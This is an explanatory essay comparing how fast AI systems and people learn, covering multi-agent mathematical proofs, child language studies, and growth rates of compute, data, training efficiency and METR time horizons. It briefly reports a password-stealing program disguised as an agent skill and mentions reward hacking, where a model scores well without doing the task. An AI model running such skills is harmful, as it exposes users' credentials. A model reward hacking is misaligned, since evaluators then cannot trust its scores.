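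None of these measurements rules out practical learning. Chen and colleagues describe ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 3,000 skills that agents can install. An agent that found a useful skill through Moltbook might do its job better without changing what it posts about. Sharing skills also spreads harmful ones. One widely read post reported that a scan of 286 skills had found a program for stealing passwords and keys, disguised as a weather tool.

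### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most impressive result from a group of agents so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can break down under a smooth outside force, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

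Using so many agents helps partly because it allows more attempts. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups, with some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others the opposite. Such a search can succeed even if the agents never communicate. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents working independently would find it.

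Agents in the same group could also share findings by messaging one another during the project. A team of nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, and OpenAI added that solution to the prompts of the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later, the company used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

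Lasting learning is harder to identify. During the run, OpenAI moved the agents to a newer version of the model that had received more training. This may have made them more capable, but OpenAI doesn't say that the extra training used anything the agents had discovered. If it didn't, any improvement from the new model came from other training, and the agents' own experience remained only in their text.

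OpenAI has not published how much each of these contributed. Measuring it would mean repeating the search on the same budget without the messages, the earlier solution or the newer model. That would be expensive, since OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. They evidently did a lot of work between messages, but one good message can save a lot of work, so these totals only hint at how much the messages contributed.

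People also contributed to the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that it relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built flows that break down but needed a less smooth force. OpenAI began its search after hearing a rumour that others had solved two famous problems. The rumour came from work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's model benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. Even the rumour alone suggested that the problem was within reach. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, suggested that knowing an unpublished solution exists might be enough to trigger millions of dollars of spending on agents.

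### What reaches the next project

The agents' weights don't change during a project, so a new team starts with the same abilities unless somebody gives it the earlier results or trains the model on them.

Written results can save agents a lot of work. In September 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents, directed by a researcher, completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers. The proof took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done, a problem they solved by sharing a map of finished and unfinished steps. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third as many tokens and no researcher directing them. They used a shared database to claim tasks and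 exchange notes.

The second team started with 47 smaller results that the first project had already proved and a list of 60 statements to work through. It also had more agents and a newer model, so the time saved doesn't measure the value of the written results alone.

Keeping a record doesn't guarantee that later agents will use it well. Lattimer and colleagues cite a finding that agents often fail to carry lessons from one task to the next, even with a memory system. The record may also be too long to read. An agent with a context window of a million tokens could take in less than a hundred-thousandth of what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote, so a person or another agent has to choose what to keep. A failed approach is easier to leave out than a finished proof, which is clearly worth keeping. But if nobody records why the approach failed, the next team may spend days trying it again.

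## Do AI systems learn faster than people?

Whether an AI system learns faster than a person depends on the unit of comparison. People learn more per word, while models learn more per hour, and the comparison changes again when it is made by energy use or between whole populations of learners. A model trains on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, but an agent built on it may have to rediscover what it found out the day before.

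### Words

A child hears roughly 100 million words by adolescence, while large language models train on more than ten trillion tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as a child hears. People therefore have much better *sample efficiency*, meaning they learn more from a given amount of experience.

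Wilkins's August 2026 article on babies and language models drew on interviews in *MIT Technology Review*, not on a new experiment. In one, the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank said that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million words.

Better training methods can close part of this gap. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. The best model in the first challenge was about 3% short of human performance on BLiMP (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). By the third, some entries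 did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*), so learning basic grammar evidently doesn't require trillions of words. But the small models were worse than both people and Llama at GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, and far worse than children at working out what a speaker implies.

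The competition also gives models some advantages. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, note that most models go through their training text 3 to 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of training. Models also only have to choose between two sentences, while people can tell that a single sentence is wrong. Training on the kind of speech that children hear had mixed effects, so simple language doesn't seem to explain how children learn so efficiently.

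Some entrants had a larger "teacher" model correct or grade the student model's writing. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these students beat the best models trained on text alone. The rules kept the teacher's probabilities hidden, which ruled out the most informative form of distillation.

*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study since published in *Science*, provides the closest comparison with real infants. The researchers recorded families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day over roughly the first 1,000 days of a child's life. For each of eight children, they trained a separate model on the words spoken around that child (6 to 27 million), in the original order. The models started with random weights and learned from sound. On average, they reached each vocabulary milestone within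 22 days of the corresponding child.

However, the models needed much more repetition. Training on each day's speech once taught them very little, so the researchers replayed recent speech at the end of each day, by analogy with memory during sleep. One child, whom they call Coral, heard about 10 million tokens a year, while Coral's model needed 250 to 300 million, or 25 to 30 times as many. Some of the agreement in timing also comes from three settings that the researchers adjusted for each child. The tests of word learning differed too. Parents reported which words their child understood, while a model only had to predict a word's sounds correctly 15 times, which doesn't require understanding the word.

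### What else a child has to learn from

Children learn through sight, sound, movement and touch as well as words, and they create their own lessons by pointing at things, according to Neuroscience News' *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI*. A word is easier to learn when the object is in view. For *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. The recordings covered under 1% of the child's waking hours over 19 months, but the model learned to match many words to the right objects.

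This objection explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because children born blind also learn to talk. In BabyLM, no entry trained on both images and text has beaten the organisers' baseline models, although Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image data they supplied were hard to use.

A child also starts with an evolved brain. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum said in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that "we start out intelligent", whereas today's AI "can start very dumb and become very smart". If evolution counts as training, a newborn has had hundreds of millions of years of it. But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, which has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes for the entire body. A model with a trillion weights takes up more than 2,000 times as much space. The genome is too small to hold the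 facts and vocabulary a person learns, but it can specify a very good way of learning them. Engineers also design how a model learns, and that design work is not counted as training data.

### Hours and energy

A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to read a training set of 15 trillion tokens. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who reads two books a week for 70 years reads 7,280 books. If each has 100,000 words, the training set equals about 15,000 lifetimes of such reading. Even the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed to have read 22,000 books, would have needed about 5,000 lifetimes.

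Such figures can support opposite conclusions. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) says that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, and presents this as evidence that children learn better. The figure could equally show how quickly a computer reads.

For a rough calculation, suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, using 10,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt, including cooling. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.

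| | Child, from birth to 13 | Imagined training run | Model compared with child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 11 trillion | 110,000 times as many |
| Words per second | 0.24 | 1.3 million | 5 million times as many |
| Time | 13 years | 100 days | about one fiftieth |
| Energy | 2.3 megawatt-hours | 24,000 megawatt-hours | 10,000 times as much |

The model finishes first because its speed more than makes up for its inefficiency. Most of that speed comes from using many chips at once. A single chip would process about 130 words a second, about 30 times as fast as a person reads. "A fiftieth of the time" doesn't mean that the model learned the same things 50 times faster, because the two learners end up with different abilities. The model can discuss tax law in dozens of languages, while the teenager can cook breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen.

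One child learns far more per unit of energy than one model. But a second child needs another 2.3 megawatt-hours to learn the same things, while copying the trained model takes almost no energy. In this example, training energy per learner is the same for children and models once about 10,000 copies of the model are in use.

Children may also do far more computation per word than small language models do. The 2019 paper on reading cites a 1989 estimate that the brain performs 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second, which adds up to between 4 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²³ over 13 years. One of the BabyLM organisers' models had 120 million weights and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total was

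6 × 1.2 × 10⁸ × 1.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸,

hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times less than the estimate for the child. Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, and nobody knows exactly how to compare its operations with a chip's. Gul and colleagues likewise say that BabyLM models may well use less computation than a child has available. More computation did go with higher scores in the *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). The link was much weaker in the third challenge, after the organisers limited how often models could repeat their text.

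### Learning from a few examples

Large models can also learn quickly from the text in a prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Suppose a user invents a code in which "dog" becomes "godka" and "pen" becomes "nepka", then asks for the code for "sun". A capable model will answer "nuska" after two examples, as most people would. But it will not retain the code in the next conversation, whereas a person who used it for a week would remember it.

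This quick learning depends on much slow learning beforehand. Charpentier and colleagues cite a 2022 study of *induction heads*, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These heads appear only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The BabyLM organisers' model processed 1.6 billion, even counting repeats. The organisers wanted to test the small models by giving them examples in a prompt, but found the models could not learn reliably that way.

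A fair comparison would therefore count prior learning for both people and models, or for neither. An adult who learns a card game in five minutes draws on decades of experience, and a model that learns it from a prompt draws on training on trillions of tokens. Both can learn the game from the same number of new examples, but only the adult retains the skill afterwards.

### Ten bits a second

Some comparisons put human thought at 10 bits a second. The figure comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a 2024 article by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister surveyed activities from typing to memory and asked how much uncertainty about the outcome a person resolves each second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that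 each character carries about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second.

The result depends heavily on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is the typed text, pressing a different key adds information, but pressing the same key harder does not. The movements that keep the typist upright add none either, though the brain has to control them too. The measured rate for speech, 39 bits a second, is four times the rate for typing, partly because a measure based on syllables doesn't fully account for what listeners can guess from the whole conversation.

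The estimate is also a poor measure of learning, because people can remember things that never affect what they do. If everything a person learned had to pass through at 10 bits a second, they could learn about 4 gigabytes in a century without sleep. Comparing that with the trillions of bits that copies of a model exchange when they share weights would be misleading, since those bits measure the size of a file. A chatbot that writes 100 tokens a second is a closer match. At about four bits per token, it produces 400 bits a second, 40 times the typist's rate.

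### Whole populations

People learn in parallel too. If 8 billion people each take in 21,000 words a day, the average for the child in the table, together they take in about 170 trillion words a day, 15 times the model's entire training set. Most of those words repeat what others are hearing, and people have to pool what they learn through speech, teaching and writing, which are far slower than sharing weights. But this pooled knowledge has accumulated for thousands of years, and a language model starts by training on it.

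Psychologists study this accumulation with *transmission chains*, in which each person sees what the previous one produced and makes a new version for the next. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces the method to Frederic Bartlett, who used it to study how memories change as people retell them. The work can improve as it passes along a chain. In 2008, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked chains of people to build paper aeroplanes or towers of spaghetti, and people later in the chain built better ones.

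AI agents lose a lot at each handover. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested agents in artificial worlds where the researchers knew what was worth passing on. Each agent left a short note for its successor. A chain of eight agents got only as far as a single agent did in about four lives. All six models tested lost ground this way. When an agent that could read the full record wrote the note, it recovered most of the loss, so the main problem was deciding what to write down, not the length of the note.

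Larger groups can do better under the right conditions. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which agents must survive and can leave objects for others, agents built on earlier creations and set up institutions. This happened only when the population could sustain itself, the agents didn't have too much to keep track of, and earlier creations remained available. Having more agents or cleverer ones was not enough. Nobody has run the human and AI experiments on the same tasks, so the results can't show which kind of group accumulates knowledge faster.

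### Is there a human doubling time?

What a person knows can double every few months for a while. Coral understood 97 words from a list of 649 at 12 months old and an estimated 632 at 24 months. That is a doubling time of 4.4 months, close to the figures people quote for AI. The count could not keep doubling because Coral already understood nearly every word on the list. Even without that limit, doubling at the same pace would require Coral to understand 175,000 words by age five, several times what most adults know.

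There is no agreed measure of adult ability for which to calculate a doubling time. IQ scores have no true zero, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of 70, and test designers reset the average to 100 whenever they update the test. Time horizons don't work either, because they measure tasks by how long people take to complete them. If programmers became twice as fast, every programming task would count as half as long, and the measured time horizon of an unchanged AI model would halve.

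Economic output growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. But output also rises when there are more workers or better machines, including AI, so its doubling time doesn't measure human learning alone.

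## How fast are computing power, data and training efficiency growing?

Researchers can measure how fast the inputs to an AI model double because they can count arithmetic operations, chips, tokens and dollars, all of which have a true zero. Human ability has no agreed unit that can double. Published doubling times for the AI inputs range from about three months to more than a year, and much of the spread arises because studies measure different things.

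### Computing power for one model

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

In the first well-known estimate, published in 2018, OpenAI found that the training compute of the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5 times a year. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues analysed 123 systems and found a doubling time of about six months, or growth of four times a year. OpenAI had used far fewer systems, and its series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that took an exceptional amount of computing for its time. In 2024 Epoch AI, the research group that Sevilla directs, estimated growth of four to five times a year, so the doubling time was still five to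 six months.

The pace since then is harder to establish, because companies often don't publish how much computing they use. A 2026 review of training efficiency in Epoch AI's newsletter says that capabilities had improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth". OpenAI seems to have been a clear case of this slow growth. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commentator gw calls it common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years.

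### Chips, data centres and agents

The world's supply of AI chips only loosely limits training compute, because a developer can train a larger model without buying more chips, by running its existing chips for longer or giving one model a larger share of them.

Global AI computing capacity passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 processors in January 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Together, the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. Chip makers rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and converts each type of chip into the number of H100s with the same performance.

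*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that total capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. In October, Epoch AI published a longer doubling time, nine months, for the capacity added each quarter rather than the total. These additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with roughly six in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT.

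The two figures can both be right, because after a surge in sales, the total sold keeps growing faster than annual sales for several years. Suppose chip makers sell 1 unit of capacity in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. The total sold is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5. In the last two years, sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, while the total grows by a factor of 3.1 and then 2.7. Epoch AI sees some sign that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

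The largest training runs need many chips in one place. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at 80,000 H100 equivalents. In June 2025 it was 300,000. Those two records alone give a doubling time of 5.5 months, so an estimate from such a short series is sensitive to its end points.

Money explains most of this growth. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their cost every 13. Performance is cost multiplied by performance per dollar, and when quantities multiply, the reciprocals of their doubling times add:

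1/9 = 1/13 + 1/T.

This means performance per dollar doubles about every 29 months. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly 70% of the growth in performance, and improved performance per dollar accounts for the rest.

Capacity to run agents grew faster than chip sales. Epoch AI estimated that the total capacity of all chips sold to date rose 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. This capacity depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic speed, because a chip has to fetch weights from memory for every token a model generates. More capacity lets a company run more agents, or run them for longer, but doesn't make any individual agent more able.

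| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest systems | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months | few systems, one of them extreme | OpenAI |
| Training compute, notable systems | 2010 to 2022 | about 6 months | depends on which systems count as notable | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute, leading models | to 2024 | 5 to 6 months | much of the computing is undisclosed | Epoch AI |
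| All AI chips sold to date | since 2022 | 7 months | 6 to 8 months (90% interval) | *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* |
| AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 9 months | possible further slowing | Epoch AI |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 7 months | few record-holders | Epoch AI |
| Leading supercomputers | to 2025 | 9 months | depends on which machines count as leading | Epoch AI |
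| Capacity to run agents | year to mid-2026 | about 5.5 months | one year only, and Epoch AI expects slower growth | Epoch AI |

### Data

Training sets have grown about as fast as training compute. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 mostly on a collection of web pages containing about 9 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. That is nearly 11 doublings in a little over five years, or one about every six months.

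The supply of human text can't keep up with this growth in training data. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A developer who started with 15 trillion tokens and doubled its dataset every six months would reach 300 trillion in a little over two years. The tenfold uncertainty about the stock has little effect on this timeline, because ten times as much text would last only another 20 months.

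When human-written text runs short, developers can repeat it, choose it more carefully or have models write more. There is no reliable doubling time for this synthetic text, because few developers disclose how much they train on, and ordinary web text now includes unlabelled pages written by chatbots. Microsoft reported that synthetic text made up 40% of the pretraining mixture for Phi-4, a model from December 2024, and rewritten web pages another 15%. Phi-4 is a poor guide to the average because it belongs to a family of small models known for using synthetic text. A share of tokens also doesn't measure how much a model learned from AI, since a rewritten page still contains the knowledge of the person who wrote the original.

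### How researchers measure training efficiency

Training efficiency is easiest to measure by comparing two models that perform equally well. If a model in 2020 took 1,000 units of compute to reach some level of performance, and a model in 2022 reached it with 125, the compute required halved three times in 24 months, or once every eight months.

Such clean pairs are rare. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes how Anson Ho and colleagues instead used 231 language models of different sizes and dates. The difficulty is that later models are also mostly larger, so it isn't obvious how much of their improvement comes from better methods. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two by fitting a formula to the models' errors in predicting text:

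error = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and Y the year of publication. E is the error that would remain even in a perfect model. The second term shrinks as models get larger, and the third as they get more data. The exponential factors also make both terms shrink over time, even when N and D stay the same, and the researchers attribute that part of the improvement to better methods.

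In this formula, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the weights by e^(a/α) and the tokens by e^(b/β). Training compute is proportional to weights times tokens, so the compute needed for a given error halves every

12 × ln 2 / (a/α + b/β) months.

The fit gave a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means developers needed about 2.8 times less compute each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times. That interval now looks too narrow, because a recalculation with updated data in the 2026 review gave 1.5 to 64 times a year, or a halving time of 2 to 20 months.

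### How a halving of compute became a doubling of capability

The original interval is still the one people remember, but they often misinterpret it. In a popular 2024 blog post, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania wrote that the best estimates showed language models' "capabilities doubling every 5 to 14 months". Ho and colleagues had instead measured how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability fell. The 5 and 14 months were the limits of uncertainty around a single estimate, not the doubling times of different capabilities.

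Turning one quantity into the other requires knowing what a model gains from more compute. A developer who needs half the compute for the old model can spend the savings on a better one, as if the budget had doubled. Researchers call compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency *effective compute*. Suppose a model's error falls with the 0.05th power of effective compute, a typical value from studies of scaling. Doubling effective compute then multiplies the error by

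2^(−0.05) = 0.966,

a reduction of 3.4%. A slightly lower error can make a large difference on some tasks and none on others, but nothing in the calculation says that capability has doubled.

The misquotation can also make progress look too slow, because it leaves out the growth in computing itself. If training compute doubles every six months and training efficiency every eight, then

1/6 + 1/8 = 1/3.4,

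and effective compute doubles every 3.4 months. It grows more than elevenfold in a year.

### Why later estimates disagree

Ho and colleagues' result has held up less well than its fame suggests. The 2026 review, whose author contributed to some of the estimates, compares it with three from 2025: one by Aaron Scher, one by Ho with another group, and one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Doubling time | Interval for the yearly gain |
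|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 7.6 months | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 7.6 months | 2 to 40 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 4.6 months | 2 to 50 times |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2.8 months | 2 to 200 times |
| Epoch AI's review, best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 2 to 50 times |

The last two intervals cover 80% and the others 95%. All of them are wide because the estimates rest on a small number of models with known or guessable training compute. Small samples can be very misleading. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, because the two companies already had different methods. An estimate based on only these two models would treat that difference as a month of progress, which implies that efficiency grows 5¹² times (about 244 million)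 in a year. Whitfill has pointed out that Ho's formula ignores such differences because it lets efficiency depend only on the date, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower as a result.

Several kinds of evidence support the review's guess of 10, but none is strong. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored far higher than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge with a similar amount of training compute, which implies gains of two to five times a year.

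Distillation also makes efficiency gains harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took only 3% of the compute. Researchers who count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher will record an enormous gain in efficiency, but only in copying existing abilities. Some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress, so distillation can't explain all of it.

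### Better data or better algorithms?

Gains in training efficiency are also called "algorithmic progress", which suggests that they come from cleverer programs. Patel and Han tested whether this is true. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

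With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. At that rate, training efficiency doubles every 13 months, which is much slower than most of the estimates in the table.

One reason may be the size of the experiment, which used millions of times less compute than the largest training runs. Small models have little capacity and bad text harms them more, so Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. New model designs may matter more for large models, because researchers invented many of them to keep large runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and small tests hardly show that benefit. The experiment also left out synthetic data. If developers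 have used up most of the good human text, there is a limit to what they can gain by filtering it again, and further gains from data will depend on how well models can write new text.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements in training efficiency grow with the amount of compute. The Epoch AI review describes an experiment that compared a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. To reach the same error, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, mostly from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

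If this is right, a few old inventions could keep raising measured efficiency for as long as developers build larger models. The apparent steady stream of discoveries would partly result from spending more on chips. Training compute and training efficiency would then not be separate inputs, and efficiency would grow more slowly whenever compute did.

The extrapolation is bold, reaching five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the study, and it yields only 2.23 times a year, well below the review's guess of 10. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) adds that the distortion depends on how people measure. In its hypothetical example, a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who looks back from the larger scale credits the design with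 the full factor of 4. A company that checks its progress every few months, as Davidson thinks AI companies do, will see little of this effect, because its runs don't grow much between checks.

### Smaller models and lower prices

The "densing law" gives a faster growth rate for a similar-sounding measure, *capability density*. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University defined a model's capability density as the number of weights a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual number of weights. A model with 4 billion weights that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months, so after a year an equally good model could have less than a tenth as many weights.

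Fewer weights don't necessarily mean less training compute. A developer can make a small model better by training it on far more text, or by distilling a large one. If a developer halves the weights, doubles the text and gets the same performance, the density rises but the number of training operations doesn't change. Capability density is therefore a better guide to how much compute a model needs to run, or to what will fit on a phone, than to how much compute it takes to train one.

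Prices have fallen at about the same speed. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or halves every 3.2 months. The rate varies a lot from case to case. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, which is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year.

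Pricing a whole question instead of a token makes sense because models' answers to benchmark questions have been getting longer. A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per question if it writes ten times as many. Prices also reflect competition, profit margins and the cost of chips, so a 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean that models became 13 times more efficient.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining losses

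More compute, better data and better methods all help a model predict text, so its prediction error can serve as a measure of their combined effect. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this error for the company's models since GPT-3.5. The measurements cover *base models*, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages, and the test text is OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training.

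The unit is the logarithm of perplexity, called *log-perplexity* or *loss*. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to choosing among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens.

The changes look tiny, but they are expensive. On the earlier assumption that error falls with the 0.05th power of effective compute, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take

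(0.91/0.76)²⁰ = 37

times as much effective compute. The exponent for OpenAI's code may well be different, and a small change in it would alter the result a great deal.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 of the models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and just under one year at the new rate.

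How sharp the break looks depends on the fit. METR has since given a range of four to ten times for the speed-up, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio is high partly because the old rate was so low. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Averaged over the three and a half years from GPT-4 to the mathematical results of September 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one. This fits gw's explanation that two years of delayed research and computing took effect at once.

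Measurement problems could explain some of the break too. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model could have a worse loss per token without predicting the text any worse. That would affect the early part of the curve more than the break in 2026.

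On 4 December, Jared Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster fall in 2026 in this curve too, but it is less distinct than in OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

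Kaplan also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but according to Techkoll, the capability indices showed no matching change in trend.

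## How fast is capability itself growing?

Pretraining loss describes base models, so researchers need other measures of what finished models can do. The two most prominent in this debate are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizon is a length of time, so it can double. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score on a scale without a true zero, so its growth can speed up or slow down, but it has no doubling time.

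### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. METR found that the time a skilled person needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, and rarely completed those that take more than about four hours. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step.

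METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long human professionals take to complete it. METR hires people in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the length is the cube root of 20 × 40 × 80, or 40 minutes. The ordinary average would be about 47 minutes, because the slowest time raises it more. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

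Next, METR runs a model on the same tasks. It connects the model to tools and to a program that lets it work over many steps, uses a small practice set to find and fix obvious problems, and then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Most of the scoring is automatic, but reviewers check suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

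METR then fits a curve to the results. The curve is *logistic*, meaning S-shaped, and it gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

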